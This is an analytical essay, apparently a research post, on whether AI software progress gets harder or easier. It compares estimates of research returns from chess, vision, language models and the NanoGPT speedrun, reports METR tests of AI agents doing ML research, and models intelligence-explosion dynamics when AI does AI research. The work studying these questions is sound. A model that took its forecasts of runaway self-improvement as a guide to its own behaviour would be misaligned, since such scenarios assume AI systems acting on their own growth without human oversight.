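There are good reasons to expect chess to differ from language models. Stockfish's programmers work on one program with one goal, and they started after half a century of chess programming, so many easy gains had probably already been made. Developers of language models can also move on to new tasks and new kinds of training data. But chess has an advantage as a guide because less of its measured progress should come from a change of scale, since training runs have grown far less in chess than in language models.

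### Vision, reinforcement learning and older software

Erdil and colleagues had data only on the average rate of progress in each of four other fields. They measured effort by counting the different authors with relevant papers in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research.

Two of the fields belong to modern AI. In computer vision, A is the inverse of the compute needed to train a model. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, A is the inverse of how much experience the system needs. The other two are older kinds of software. SAT solvers look for a way to make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best way to use limited resources, such as trucks or factory time.

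| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Number of authors doubled every | r (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8 years | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

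The third column follows from the simple ratios of growth rates that Erdil and colleagues report alongside their main estimates.

The highest estimate has the weakest support. It relies on a two-year doubling time for SAT solvers, which Erdil and colleagues inferred from another study's abstract rather than from a direct measurement. According to that abstract, algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as hardware. They combined this claim with the usual two-year doubling time of Moore's law.

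These estimates also constrain φ very little without an outside assumption about λ. For computer vision, the method gives a β of 0.99, which puts φ very close to zero, but the 90% range for φ runs from −3.1 to 0.78. The central value mostly reflects the researchers' starting assumptions, which gave β a median of 1.

In vision and reinforcement learning, the main estimates are close to the simple ratios of growth rates, 1.45 and 1.66. This agreement gives little support to the estimates, because an average growth rate can't show whether progress was slowing down. In chess, where Erdil and colleagues could follow progress over the whole period, their estimate was only about a third of the simple ratio. The same proportional correction would reduce r for vision to about 0.5, which implies that φ is −1 if λ is 1, and zero if λ is 0.5. There is no particular reason to expect a correction of that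 size in vision, but a more detailed record of progress could change the estimate a lot.

In a 2025 essay, Ho and Whitfill used the same statistical method but counted papers instead of authors. Their estimate for vision is a little lower, at 1.26, with a 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09. They also found a central value above 1 for reinforcement learning.

### Language models

Ho and Whitfill's highest estimate of r is 1.89, for language models, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21. If λ is 1, that estimate implies a φ of 0.47, and even the bottom of the range implies a φ slightly above zero. They measured effort by counting papers that OpenAlex lists under both natural language processing and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks).

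The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort in this field because it leaves out computing power and the research that companies keep private. If these have grown faster than published research, the estimate of r is too high.

Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second calculation with data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while they put growth in algorithmic efficiency at about 3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third, based on OpenAI's research budget. In logarithms, the calculation is

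r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

This is about half the estimate from papers. It makes φ slightly negative (−0.04) if λ is 1, and 0.48 if λ is 0.5. Counting only OpenAI's staff would give an r of 1.29, so about two-thirds of the fall comes from replacing papers with staff and the rest from adding compute.

The compute figure is a proxy for experimental compute. It covers all of OpenAI's compute spending, including large training runs and serving customers, and experimental compute may have grown at a different rate. A dollar also buys more compute than it used to, so the amount of compute probably grew faster than the spending, which would lower r further. Leaving out academic research probably has the opposite effect.

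The weight given to compute has little effect on r. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute's share was 59%. Ho and Whitfill get about 75% when they count only research staff, include pay in stock and use a broader definition of research spending. Moving between these weights changes r only from 0.99 to 0.93, because staff and compute both grew quickly.

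A much lower weight comes from Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*. They found that employees receive about 80% of the value added by American companies that provide research services, which leaves 20% for capital such as computers. With that weight, r for language models would be 1.17. Across all these weights, φ ranges from −0.08 to 0.15 if λ is 1.

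The growth rate of A has a larger effect. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with older designs suggest that efficiency grew about 2.1-fold a year, although mostly before the period covered by the OpenAI data. Ho's later guess, which includes post-training, is 10-fold a year. With the same growth in effort, r is 0.64 at the lower rate and 2.0 at the higher one. If λ is 1, φ is −0.55 at the lower rate and 0.5 at the higher one. If λ is 0.5, φ is positive at both rates, at 0.22 and 0.75.

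### Estimates adjusted for AI-driven research

In two 2025 reports, the research organisation Forethought examines what would happen if AI systems took over AI research while the amount of hardware stayed the same. Both reports start from the estimates by Erdil and colleagues and adjust them for that situation.

The earlier report also estimates r for algorithms in general, most of which are unrelated to AI. In a study of many families of algorithms, the median family became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of computer programming jobs in the United States grew about 12-fold, while bachelor's degrees in computer science grew about 25-fold and master's degrees about 20-fold. Forethought uses a rough growth rate of 7% a year for research effort and divides 28% by 7% to get an r of about 4.

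The report advises readers to treat this number with particular caution. One weakness is that it relies on a median. Close to half of the families had hardly improved, so the median family is only just outside that group, and a slightly different selection of algorithms could have put r near zero.

Forethought also considers progress that these measures miss. Post-training methods multiply the gains from better training, and researchers find ways to give models new abilities. Forethought suggests that each of these could up to double r. Its best guess is that r is between 1 and 4 today, but between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stops growing.

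Tom Davidson, who worked on both reports, arrives at a single central value with Tom Houlden in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start with the vision estimate and adjust it five times:

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | Developers can use more efficient training to make more capable models | 2.8 |
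| Multiply by about 1.45 | Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Multiply by about 0.75 | Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers can't move on to larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

The upward adjustments depend on how Davidson and Houlden define progress. They count software as having doubled when an improvement helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. Small machine learning experiments suggest that each doubling of training efficiency produces about 1.7 doublings of software, studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5, and Davidson and Houlden settle on 2.

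The first downward adjustment accounts for the loss of additional experiments. It is fairly small because the largest models have grown along with compute, so the number of full-size experiments hasn't risen.

The next adjustment accounts for gains that become available at each new scale. The vision estimate assumes that efficiency doubled every 9 months while researchers were using more and more compute. OpenAI's AlexNet comparison, which held performance fixed, gave a doubling time of about 16 months. Davidson and Houlden treat the difference as the effect of growing scale and multiply r by 9/16. The two studies also used different methods and covered different years, so scale may explain only part of the gap.

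The last adjustment is the most speculative. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could become about ten billion times more efficient before it reaches its limits, which is ten tenfold gains. They assume that r falls in a straight line from 1.7 to zero over those ten gains, or by 0.17 with each. Three such gains by 2030 would reduce r by about 0.5.

Forethought gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around its central value of 1.2, simply by dividing and multiplying by three. Without the two upward adjustments, the central value would be well below 1. In an appendix, Forethought tries to avoid the more speculative adjustment by counting only savings in the compute needed to run a model, which gives an r of 1 to 2. But this estimate also leaves out the downward adjustments for hardware, which would reduce the range to about 0.4 to 0.8, even before allowing for limits to software.

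This r also has a different relationship to φ, because it measures the effect of doubling only the labour of researchers or AI systems while experimental compute stays the same. Davidson and Houlden assume that labour accounts for half of research effort, so the formula becomes φ = 1 − 0.5λ/r. With their central λ of 0.6, φ is 0.75 for their broad measure of software, which they assume doubles twice as often as training efficiency. For training efficiency itself, the same assumptions imply a φ of 0.5.

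### From r to φ

The next table converts the main estimates into values of φ. The range for chess comes from the estimate's standard error, and the last row uses Davidson and Houlden's version of the formula.

| Field and measure of effort | Source | r (90% range where available) | φ if λ = 1 | φ if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, tests | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 (0.58 to 1.07) | −0.20 | 0.40 |
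| Vision, authors | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Vision, papers | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Reinforcement learning, authors | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Language models, papers | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Language models, OpenAI staff and compute | Ho and Whitfill | 0.96 | −0.04 | 0.48 |
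| SAT solvers, authors | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Linear programming, authors | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Algorithms in general, jobs and degrees | Forethought | about 4 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| AI software, after adjustments | Forethought | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6, by judgement) | 0.58 | 0.79 |

If λ is 1, eight of the ten central values of φ are positive. The exceptions are the values for chess and for the language model estimate that includes compute. If λ is 0.5, all ten are positive.

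The ranges are less conclusive. With a λ of 1, only the estimates for SAT solvers and for language models measured by papers have 90% ranges entirely above zero. With a λ of 0.5, the ranges for chess and vision are also entirely above zero, but those for reinforcement learning and linear programming still include negative values.

We can't use the table to determine whether φ might be 1 or more. The formula always gives a value below 1 because it assumes that growing effort has produced steady progress, and so subtracts a positive number from 1. If progress in one of these fields has been speeding up by more than the growth in effort can explain, the formula will still give a value below 1.

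The agreement between the rows is also weaker evidence than it would be if the ten estimates were independent. Researchers at Epoch AI produced the first eight, most of them with the same method, and Forethought started from their vision estimate. A flaw in the shared method, such as a poor measure of research effort, could bias many of the estimates in the same direction.

### Which value of λ is more realistic?

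Apart from Stockfish, the most direct evidence on λ comes from Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson's *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022). They collected data on 151 computer vision models from 2012 to 2021 and estimated how much a paper's progress depended on its authors and its compute. The models performed two tasks, identifying the main object in a picture and locating several objects in a picture.

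They needed a measure of progress that wouldn't stall as accuracy approached 100%, so they defined A as the odds of a correct answer. Improving accuracy from 80% to 90%, for example, raises A from 4 to 9. They compared each model with the baselines other researchers were using at the time.

They measured the researchers' contribution by training a neural network on about 49,000 machine learning publications. The network learned to predict a paper's citations and the quality of its journal or conference from its authors' track records, and gave each team a single "human capital" score. This score predicted both outcomes much better than simple counts of earlier papers or citations.

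Besiroglu and colleagues found that 1% more compute was associated with 0.15–0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human capital with 0.28–0.30%. The two exponents add up to 0.42 to 0.47, which corresponds to λ and is close to the λ of 0.39 for Stockfish. Doubling both inputs would therefore speed up progress by only 34–39%, which suggests that the right-hand column of the table is more realistic than the column for λ = 1.

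The match may be partly a coincidence. The human capital score has no natural unit, so doubling it is not the same as doubling the number of researchers. Using more compute can also make a vision model more accurate without any new idea, so part of the effect of compute is not a return to research. On the other hand, the study compares separate papers and doesn't account for teams that duplicate each other's discoveries. Including that effect would lower λ and, for a given r, raise φ.

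Besiroglu and colleagues did not estimate φ. They let each year have its own average rate of progress, which absorbs the effect of the existing stock of ideas along with everything else that changed from year to year. To illustrate how AI could affect economic growth, they assumed a φ of 0.5, in line with a survey of earlier estimates.

If papers or patents are a good measure of new ideas, Douglas and Verstyuk's model amounts to assuming different values, with λ equal to 1 and φ equal to 0. They model the yearly number of AI papers and patents with a weight of 0.2 on compute and 0.8 on labour. These weights add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the output, which corresponds to a λ of 1. Douglas and Verstyuk also treat productivity as constant apart from random variation, so past discoveries don't affect it, which corresponds to a φ of 0.

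The model accounts for 88% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of papers, and 93% for patents, over about five decades. But the inputs and outputs all rose over that time, so other combinations of λ and φ could probably fit about as well. In the last decade, papers and patents have mostly fallen below the model's predictions, while scores on AI tests have tended to exceed them, so the choice of progress measure matters here too.

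The model's measure of compute adds to the uncertainty. Douglas and Verstyuk estimated the computing power of all American companies and assumed that AI research used a constant share of it, though they acknowledge that the share has probably risen. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had revenue equal to 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. If AI research used a growing share of compute, effort rose faster than they assumed, and any estimate of φ from their data would have to be lower.

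## Have gains become harder to find in a public training contest?

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, a 1% gain seems to have taken about as much human work in early 2026 as in early 2025. That would put φ close to 1, higher than the estimates for chess, vision or language models as a whole. But A only doubled over that period, and the figures for human work are rough guesses.

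### The contest and its records

Contestants train a model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on a standard collection of web text, about as good as the smallest version of GPT-2. The chips and the target are fixed, but contestants can change almost everything else. A is therefore the inverse of the training time. Every record comes with its code, so anyone can see which ideas worked and in what order.

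METR used an AI coding assistant to classify the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026 by the source of their ideas. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0, and ideas the contestants invented 1.6. On a log scale, imports account for about 55% of the gain and inventions for about 14%.

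Invention became more common over time. Only one of the first 20 records introduced an invention, compared with a third of the later records. That early invention, an optimizer called Muon, cut training time by 21%, and developers of much larger models, such as Kimi K2, later adopted it. METR describes the early progress as catching up with frontier research. Contestants began with known techniques that nobody had yet applied to this program, and had to invent more once they had used most of them.

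According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by 20% in three months. A pause like this might mean that ideas are running out, or only that few people are working on the problem. To tell which, we need to know how much work went into each record.

### The cost of a 1% gain

METR interviewed two contestants who had set 25 of the 82 records up to April 2026. They recalled spending 142 hours on six of these records, or about 14 hours for each 1% of the combined 9.8% speedup. METR also asked an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate the work behind every record, based on the record's code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates for the six records were too low on average, so METR multiplied all of the model's estimates by 1.58.

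The result was about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1% gain since January 2025. The cost stayed about the same as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5 minutes, and the two contestants had the same impression.

If λ is 1, the effort needed for a 1% gain is proportional to A^β. A doubled over this period. If that effort stayed constant, then 2^β = 1, so β = 0 and φ = 1.

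METR finds this surprising and doubts it would hold over a wider range. In interviews, the contestants said their tools and intuitions had improved but the remaining ideas were harder to find. These two effects seem to have cancelled out, which may explain the result.

Faster training probably helped too, because a contestant can test twice as many ideas on the same chips when each run takes half as long. Developers of frontier models get less of this benefit if they use efficiency gains to train larger models, so φ may be lower for them.

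### How wrong could the estimate be?

Because A only doubled, a modest error in the trend would change φ a lot. If the effort needed for a 1% gain actually rose by 41%, φ would be 0.5, and if it doubled, φ would be 0.

The AI model's estimates are too noisy to rule out the smaller increase. They average 13 hours per record and typically differ from that average by about 8 hours. With about 30 records in each half of the period, a 41% rise would make the second-half average only about two hours higher than the first, and chance could easily produce a difference that large. However, METR told the model that later records involve more complex code, which takes longer to change. Its estimates still showed no upward trend, which makes the result a little more convincing.

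Failed attempts are harder to account for. The interviews include the contestants' own failures, which took up most of their time. For one record, about 20 of the 25 hours went into exploration, mostly of ideas that didn't work. But nobody has counted the hours of people who tried and never set a record. METR is somewhat reassured that 10 of the 38 contributors produced 90% of the speedup. This seems like weak evidence, because it covers only people who succeeded at least once. If more people have been failing over time, the true effort per gain has risen and φ is below 1.

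The total also leaves out time spent thinking about ideas in general. One contestant put this at about 500 hours over a year, nearly a third of METR's estimate of 1,650 hours for everyone in the contest.

Ideas from outside the contest have a larger effect on the estimate. Before January 2025, most ideas were imported or adapted, and a 1% gain cost only about $200. Contestants had put in work worth about $50,000 by the time training was 14 times as fast as at the start, and about $250,000 by the time it was 33 times as fast. If λ is 1 and we fit a single exponent to both periods, β is about 2 and φ is about −1, which indicates strong fishing out.

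That estimate is misleading, because other researchers had already done most of the work behind the early gains. It also implies that the effort needed for a 1% gain more than quadrupled after January 2025, although METR found no increase over that period. The later estimate has a milder version of the same problem, because three of the six records that the contestants described drew on published research, and METR didn't count the hours behind those papers. If the amount of research behind each borrowed idea has grown, φ is lower than the contest suggests.

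METR also reports that an invented idea took about eight times as much work per 1% gain as an imported one. This figure comes from the AI model, and part of the gap reflects the model's instructions, which stated that inventions usually require more exploration. The gap doesn't appear in the interviews, where the three records based on published research took about 17 hours per 1% gain and the other three took about 13.

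It is also unclear how well the results apply to larger models. The contest model has about 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), and frontier models are thousands of times larger. Gundlach found similar gains in a parallel contest with a 350-million-parameter model, where contestants carried over most of the improvements in a single step. But the gains were slightly larger for the smaller model, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the changes are unlikely to work at larger scales.

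Some of the speedrun's improvements clearly work in other projects. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy reported that he could train a model that beats the original GPT-2 for about $73, compared with the roughly $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019, and that many of his latest improvements came from the speedrun's code. But the speedrun can't show how the largest gains in language models, which depend on scale, affect later research.

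### Two much larger gains

Between January 2025 and April 2026, no record cut the training time by more than 8%. Later in 2026, contestants made two much larger gains. One record combined changes that cut the time from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds. In October, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) described a method that reduced the time to 6.7 seconds.

Brunborg used the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle while the H100 chips trained the model, to build a table showing which words tend to follow each short sequence of words in a collection of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints help a lot with passages that appear only a few times, which are hard for language models to learn, but most of the overall gain comes from standard short phrases and other ordinary text.

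A sixfold speedup equals almost 180 successive gains of 1%. At 16 hours each, those gains would have taken more than 2,800 hours, well above METR's estimate of the time spent on the whole contest up to April. So the average time per small gain can be a poor predictor of how much progress research will produce. If the distribution of ideas has a thick upper tail, as in some versions of Kortum's search model, a few discoveries account for much of the progress, and a period without one makes research look less productive than it is.

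This gain doesn't show that φ is above 1. Part of it may be unrepeatable, because contestants can put idle processors to work only once. The table also draws on 37 billion words and word pieces, including passages that the model probably never sees in training. A frontier model that has already trained on most of the available text might gain much less from the table's hints.

### Why an AI agent can stall

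AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, have also taken part in the contest. They can stop finding improvements while people are still finding more. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the upper branches, whereas human pickers are slower but can reach the whole tree.

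Suppose that a share s of the possible gains is within the agent's reach. If x is spending on human researchers and y is spending on agents, the share of gains that nobody has found yet is

remaining = s e^(−hx − gy) + (1 − s) e^(−hx)

Here h and g are the rates at which humans and agents find the gains within their reach. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only humans can. For example, suppose that the agent can reach 30% of the gains and finds them ten times as fast as people do (s = 0.3, h = 0.1 and g = 1):

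| Budget | Gains found by humans alone | Gains found by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% |
| 2 | 18% | 26% |
| 4 | 33% | 29% |
| 10 | 63% | 30% |

The agent is ahead until the budget reaches about 3.4. Doubling its budget from 2 to 4 adds only three percentage points, because a second copy of the agent looks for the same apples as the first. So two agents can fall short of two human researchers even when one agent matches one researcher.

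The factor e^(−hx) appears in both terms, so each unit of human spending removes the same percentage of the remaining gains, whatever the agent has done. This result assumes that people search the whole tree at random. If people usually pick the low apples first, an agent that clears those apples will leave them with harder work. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that real researchers direct their search and say it isn't clear how much this would change the results.

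They also connect the model to the idea production function by choosing a scale for A on which human research alone has constant returns. On the same scale, the returns to agents fall towards zero as they use up the gains within their reach, so a single φ can't describe both. The level of A also isn't enough to predict an agent's progress, because the agent will have more left to find in a program that only humans have worked on than in an equally efficient one that agents have worked on.

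### Agents in the contest

METR tested this kind of limit by running six AI models as agents, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each had a budget of up to $10,000 for its own running costs and for chips for experiments. METR then calculated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and the agent would achieve the same speedup. The agent is better value than the human only at budgets below this horizon.

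GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest, at $3,300, with a total speedup of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a speedup of about 1%. These gains are about as large as one or two typical human contributions.

The agents mostly adjusted settings, and GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the two newest models' ideas were good enough to accept but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer rejected other ideas as too brittle, such as freezing part of the model once its loss had almost reached the target.

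The horizons depend heavily on the uncertain cost of human work. If people needed only $1,000 for a 1% gain, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, compared with $14,400 if they needed $10,000. Wasteful experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most of the agents' runs. METR expects a more efficient setup to reduce the cost but doesn't think it would raise the maximum speedup much.

According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the tests didn't include newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, from the AI company Prime Intellect, reports results for both in a related contest, where participants try to reach a target loss in the fewest training steps and can change only the optimizer and a few other settings. The baseline was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Opus 4.8 closed 39% of that gap, Opus 5 54%, and Fable 5 82%.

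Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap after 24 hours and needed another week or so to double that. Its returns diminished, but it kept improving for much longer than we might expect of a weak agent under the apple-picking model. Some of its progress could also have come from memory, because the human records are public. When METR started agents from a 2024 record in the main contest, Opus 4.7 explicitly applied improvements it recalled from later records.

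### One agent's limit and the field's

When an agent stalls, it has run out of gains that it can find, but many others may remain. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks and cut the optimizer record by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930 steps. By August, the human record was 2,600 steps, another 11% lower. The agents had missed most of the available gains, although people may have used AI to find some of the rest.

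A fished-out field differs from a single agent reaching its limit because the remaining ideas are hard for everyone. A more capable agent may get past an older agent's limit even if the supply of ideas hasn't changed. If economists estimated φ from a single agent's run, they would mistake that agent's limit for a shortage of ideas. They could make the opposite mistake just after a company releases a new model, when that model is quickly making gains that earlier ones couldn't.

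People can also create new gains for agents to find. An invention such as Muon comes with settings that need tuning, and the agents in METR's tests did more tuning than anything else. Cunningham and Shetty leave this effect out of their model for simplicity, but mention it as one reason overall progress may look smooth even if each generation of agents stalls.

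## What does the sign mean when AI does the research?

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress keeps accelerating only if λ and φ add up to more than 1. Since λ is at most 1, φ has to be positive, but a positive φ isn't enough. This assumes that the AI workforce grows in proportion to A. If the workforce grows faster than that, progress can accelerate even when past discoveries make later ones harder.

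### The new threshold

When people do the research, a rise in A doesn't create more researchers. With AI researchers it does, because the same chips can run twice as many of them once A has doubled. Let C be the fixed amount of computing power that runs them, and suppose that they are as good as human researchers. Research effort is then R = C × A, and the idea production function becomes

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(λ + φ)

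Ord (2026) derives the same exponent in the β notation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He notes that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, used the same approach in 1985 to model AI speeding up Moore's law.

Percentage growth now speeds up if λ + φ is above 1. For any φ below 1, this is the same as r > 1, because λ > 1 − φ means that λ/(1 − φ) > 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1 − λ − φ) times as long as the one before. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and that the first doubling takes six months:

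| φ | λ + φ | r | Each doubling relative to the last | The same with constant effort | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 2 times as long | 2.83 times | 256 years |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 1.15 times as long | 1.62 times | 21 months |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 0.93 times as long | 1.32 times | 3.2 months |

If λ is 0.5 and φ is 0.3, progress still slows down, even though past discoveries help researchers and every discovery adds to the AI workforce. Progress speeds up only if φ exceeds 0.5. The earlier estimates of φ for AI software fall on both sides of that threshold, with chess at 0.40 and computer vision at 0.65.

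λ must be exactly 1 for the sign of φ alone to determine whether progress accelerates. That assumption could be reasonable if better software made AI researchers faster instead of more numerous. In their simulations for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden apply λ to the number of AI systems working in parallel but not to their speed. A researcher who thinks twice as fast doesn't duplicate more of other researchers' work. If all gains went into speed, effort would have an exponent of 1, and progress would accelerate whenever φ was positive. In practice, experiments also take time, and faster thinking doesn't make chips run them faster.

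### Fizzling out can still be fast

In the earlier Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the feedback loop with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of AI software. The same chips can then run two AI researchers.

Suppose the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18. The growing workforce needs 2 months for the first doubling, 3 for the second and 4.5 for the third, so progress keeps slowing. If the second and third doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Research still gets harder, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Taken literally, this arithmetic implies infinite progress after eight months.

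The toy model leaves out duplicated work, so λ is 1 and the dividing line is φ = 0. Tripling the number of papers per doubling gives φ = −0.58, and multiplying it by 1.5 gives φ = 0.42.

Eth and Davidson also show that AI software could improve a lot even if each doubling took longer than the last. They assume that software doubles in the first month after AI takes over the research and that r is 0.7, which implies a φ of −0.43 without duplication. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in under a year. They think this may be similar to the recent yearly improvement in leading AI systems from software and hardware combined. A negative φ would therefore mean that the pace was going to fall, but not that the first year would be slow. If r were 3 instead, the next doublings would take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

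### When models get smarter as well as cheaper

AI research labour doesn't have to grow exactly in proportion to A. Suppose that each doubling of A produces θ (theta) doublings of AI research labour. The exponent on A then becomes λθ + φ, and progress accelerates if

λθ + φ > 1, or equivalently θr > 1

When A measures training efficiency, as it usually does, θ can be below 1. According to Forethought, the results on balancing model size and training data imply that a fourfold gain in training efficiency reduces the compute needed to run a model of the same ability by a factor of between two and four. A twofold reduction corresponds to a θ of 0.5. With λ at 0.5 and φ at 0.6, which produced acceleration in the first table, the exponent then falls to 0.85 and each doubling takes 11% longer than the last.

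Theta can be above 1 if developers use the savings to train a more capable model. Davidson and Houlden's adjustment for this corresponds to a θ of 2. The φ needed for acceleration falls as θ rises:

| θ | φ must exceed, if λ = 1 | φ must exceed, if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −3 | −1 |

Progress can therefore accelerate despite fishing out if smarter models add enough research labour. For example, when φ is −0.5 and θ is 2, progress accelerates if λ is 1 but slows if λ is 0.5. In the second case, each doubling takes only 1.41 times as long as the last, instead of twice as long.

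θ is even harder to measure than φ. We can count how many copies of a model fit on a set of chips, but to include improvements in ability, we have to decide how many copies of the old model would be as useful as one copy of the new one.

### Can many weak researchers replace a strong one?

Ord calls the basic model a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because a rise in A produces more AI researchers but not smarter ones. If a problem is too hard for one of them, a million copies may not solve it either.

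A milder version of this objection is that the first AI systems to match human experts may do so only by thinking for a very long time. Eth and Davidson consider a case where a system needs thousands of seconds to do as much useful work as an expert does in one. Ten million such systems would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. But efficiency gains would steadily shorten that time, so this is mostly a reason to expect a later start.

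A limit on quality is more serious. If weak researchers run out of ideas they can find, as in the apple-picking model, adding copies eventually contributes nothing. In the formula, θ falls towards zero, and progress accelerates only if φ alone is above 1. Among the estimates for AI software, only the NanoGPT speedrun result, at around 1, gives much support to a φ that high.

Forecasts suggest that quality could matter a great deal. Forethought cites estimates from the AI 2027 scenario, a detailed forecast of AI development, that a "superhuman coder" would speed up AI progress 5-fold and a "superhuman AI researcher" would speed it up 417-fold. The coder may still have weaker judgment about what to research. These figures are guesses, but few people would expect such a gap if copies of the coder could substitute for the researcher. Cunningham and colleagues list "research taste", the ability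 to choose promising directions, among the things their model doesn't yet include.

The same argument can favour acceleration. If no number of weak researchers equals a strong one, then a discovery that makes every AI researcher stronger is worth more than any number of extra copies, and θ could be very high as long as such discoveries continue. Ord treats the pure efficiency model as a rough lower bound, since AI systems can also work on raising their own intelligence. This seems right if weak researchers can find the improvements that would make them strong, but if only strong researchers can find those, the process may stall before the weak ones improve enough.

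### When AI changes φ itself

So far, AI has entered the equation only as additional research effort. It could also help researchers benefit more from past discoveries, for example by finding the relevant result among millions of papers, which would raise φ. With λ at 0.5 and φ at 0.3, progress slows down because the exponents add up to 0.8, which is less than 1. If AI raised φ to 0.55, the sum would be 1.05 and progress would accelerate.

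Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, model both possibilities for the economy as a whole. In the version where AI changes φ, the spillover parameter for general technology depends on the stock of AI technology relative to the stock of general technology:

φ = ln(c + AI stock / general stock)

If the constant c is zero, φ is −0.69 when the AI stock is half the general stock, 0 when the two are equal, 0.69 when the AI stock is twice the general stock, and 1 when it is about 2.7 times the general stock. An economy could therefore move from fishing out to standing on shoulders as AI accumulates.

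In their model, however, a higher φ makes general technology grow faster, which stops the ratio from rising further, and growth then depends on the number of human researchers. The formula is also somewhat arbitrary, because there is no natural unit for comparing a stock of AI technology with everything else people know. With different units, the same economy would have a different φ.

In the version where AI adds to research effort, AI makes general researchers more productive, and general technology does the same for AI researchers. Almeida and colleagues take their difficulty exponents from Bloom and colleagues, using 3.1 for general technology and the semiconductor value of 0.4 for AI. They set λ at 0.8 in both fields and let the number of human researchers grow by 1% a year. Growth settles at 1.6% a year for general technology and 5.2% for AI. Across all their models, they conclude that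 explosive growth would require unusual combinations of parameters and isn't imminent.

This conclusion depends heavily on whether people or AI systems do the AI research. In Almeida and colleagues' equations, AI helps with every kind of research except research on AI, which people still do. If AI systems did that research and their labour grew in proportion to AI technology, the difficulty exponent of 0.4 and the λ of 0.8 would give an r of 2, and progress in AI would accelerate without any help from the rest of the economy. Almeida and colleagues set aside AI that can replace all human labour as science fiction, but AI agents already do some AI research.

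The distinction between effort and spillovers also affects how useful past data are. Estimates of φ from human research remain relevant if AI systems simply do what human researchers did. But if AI changes how knowledge accumulates, those estimates may not be relevant, and we would have to estimate φ again from research that AI has done.

### How many years of progress fit into one?

Davidson and Houlden ran thousands of simulations to estimate how large an acceleration could be. In each one, they drew the uncertain inputs at random and calculated how software would progress.

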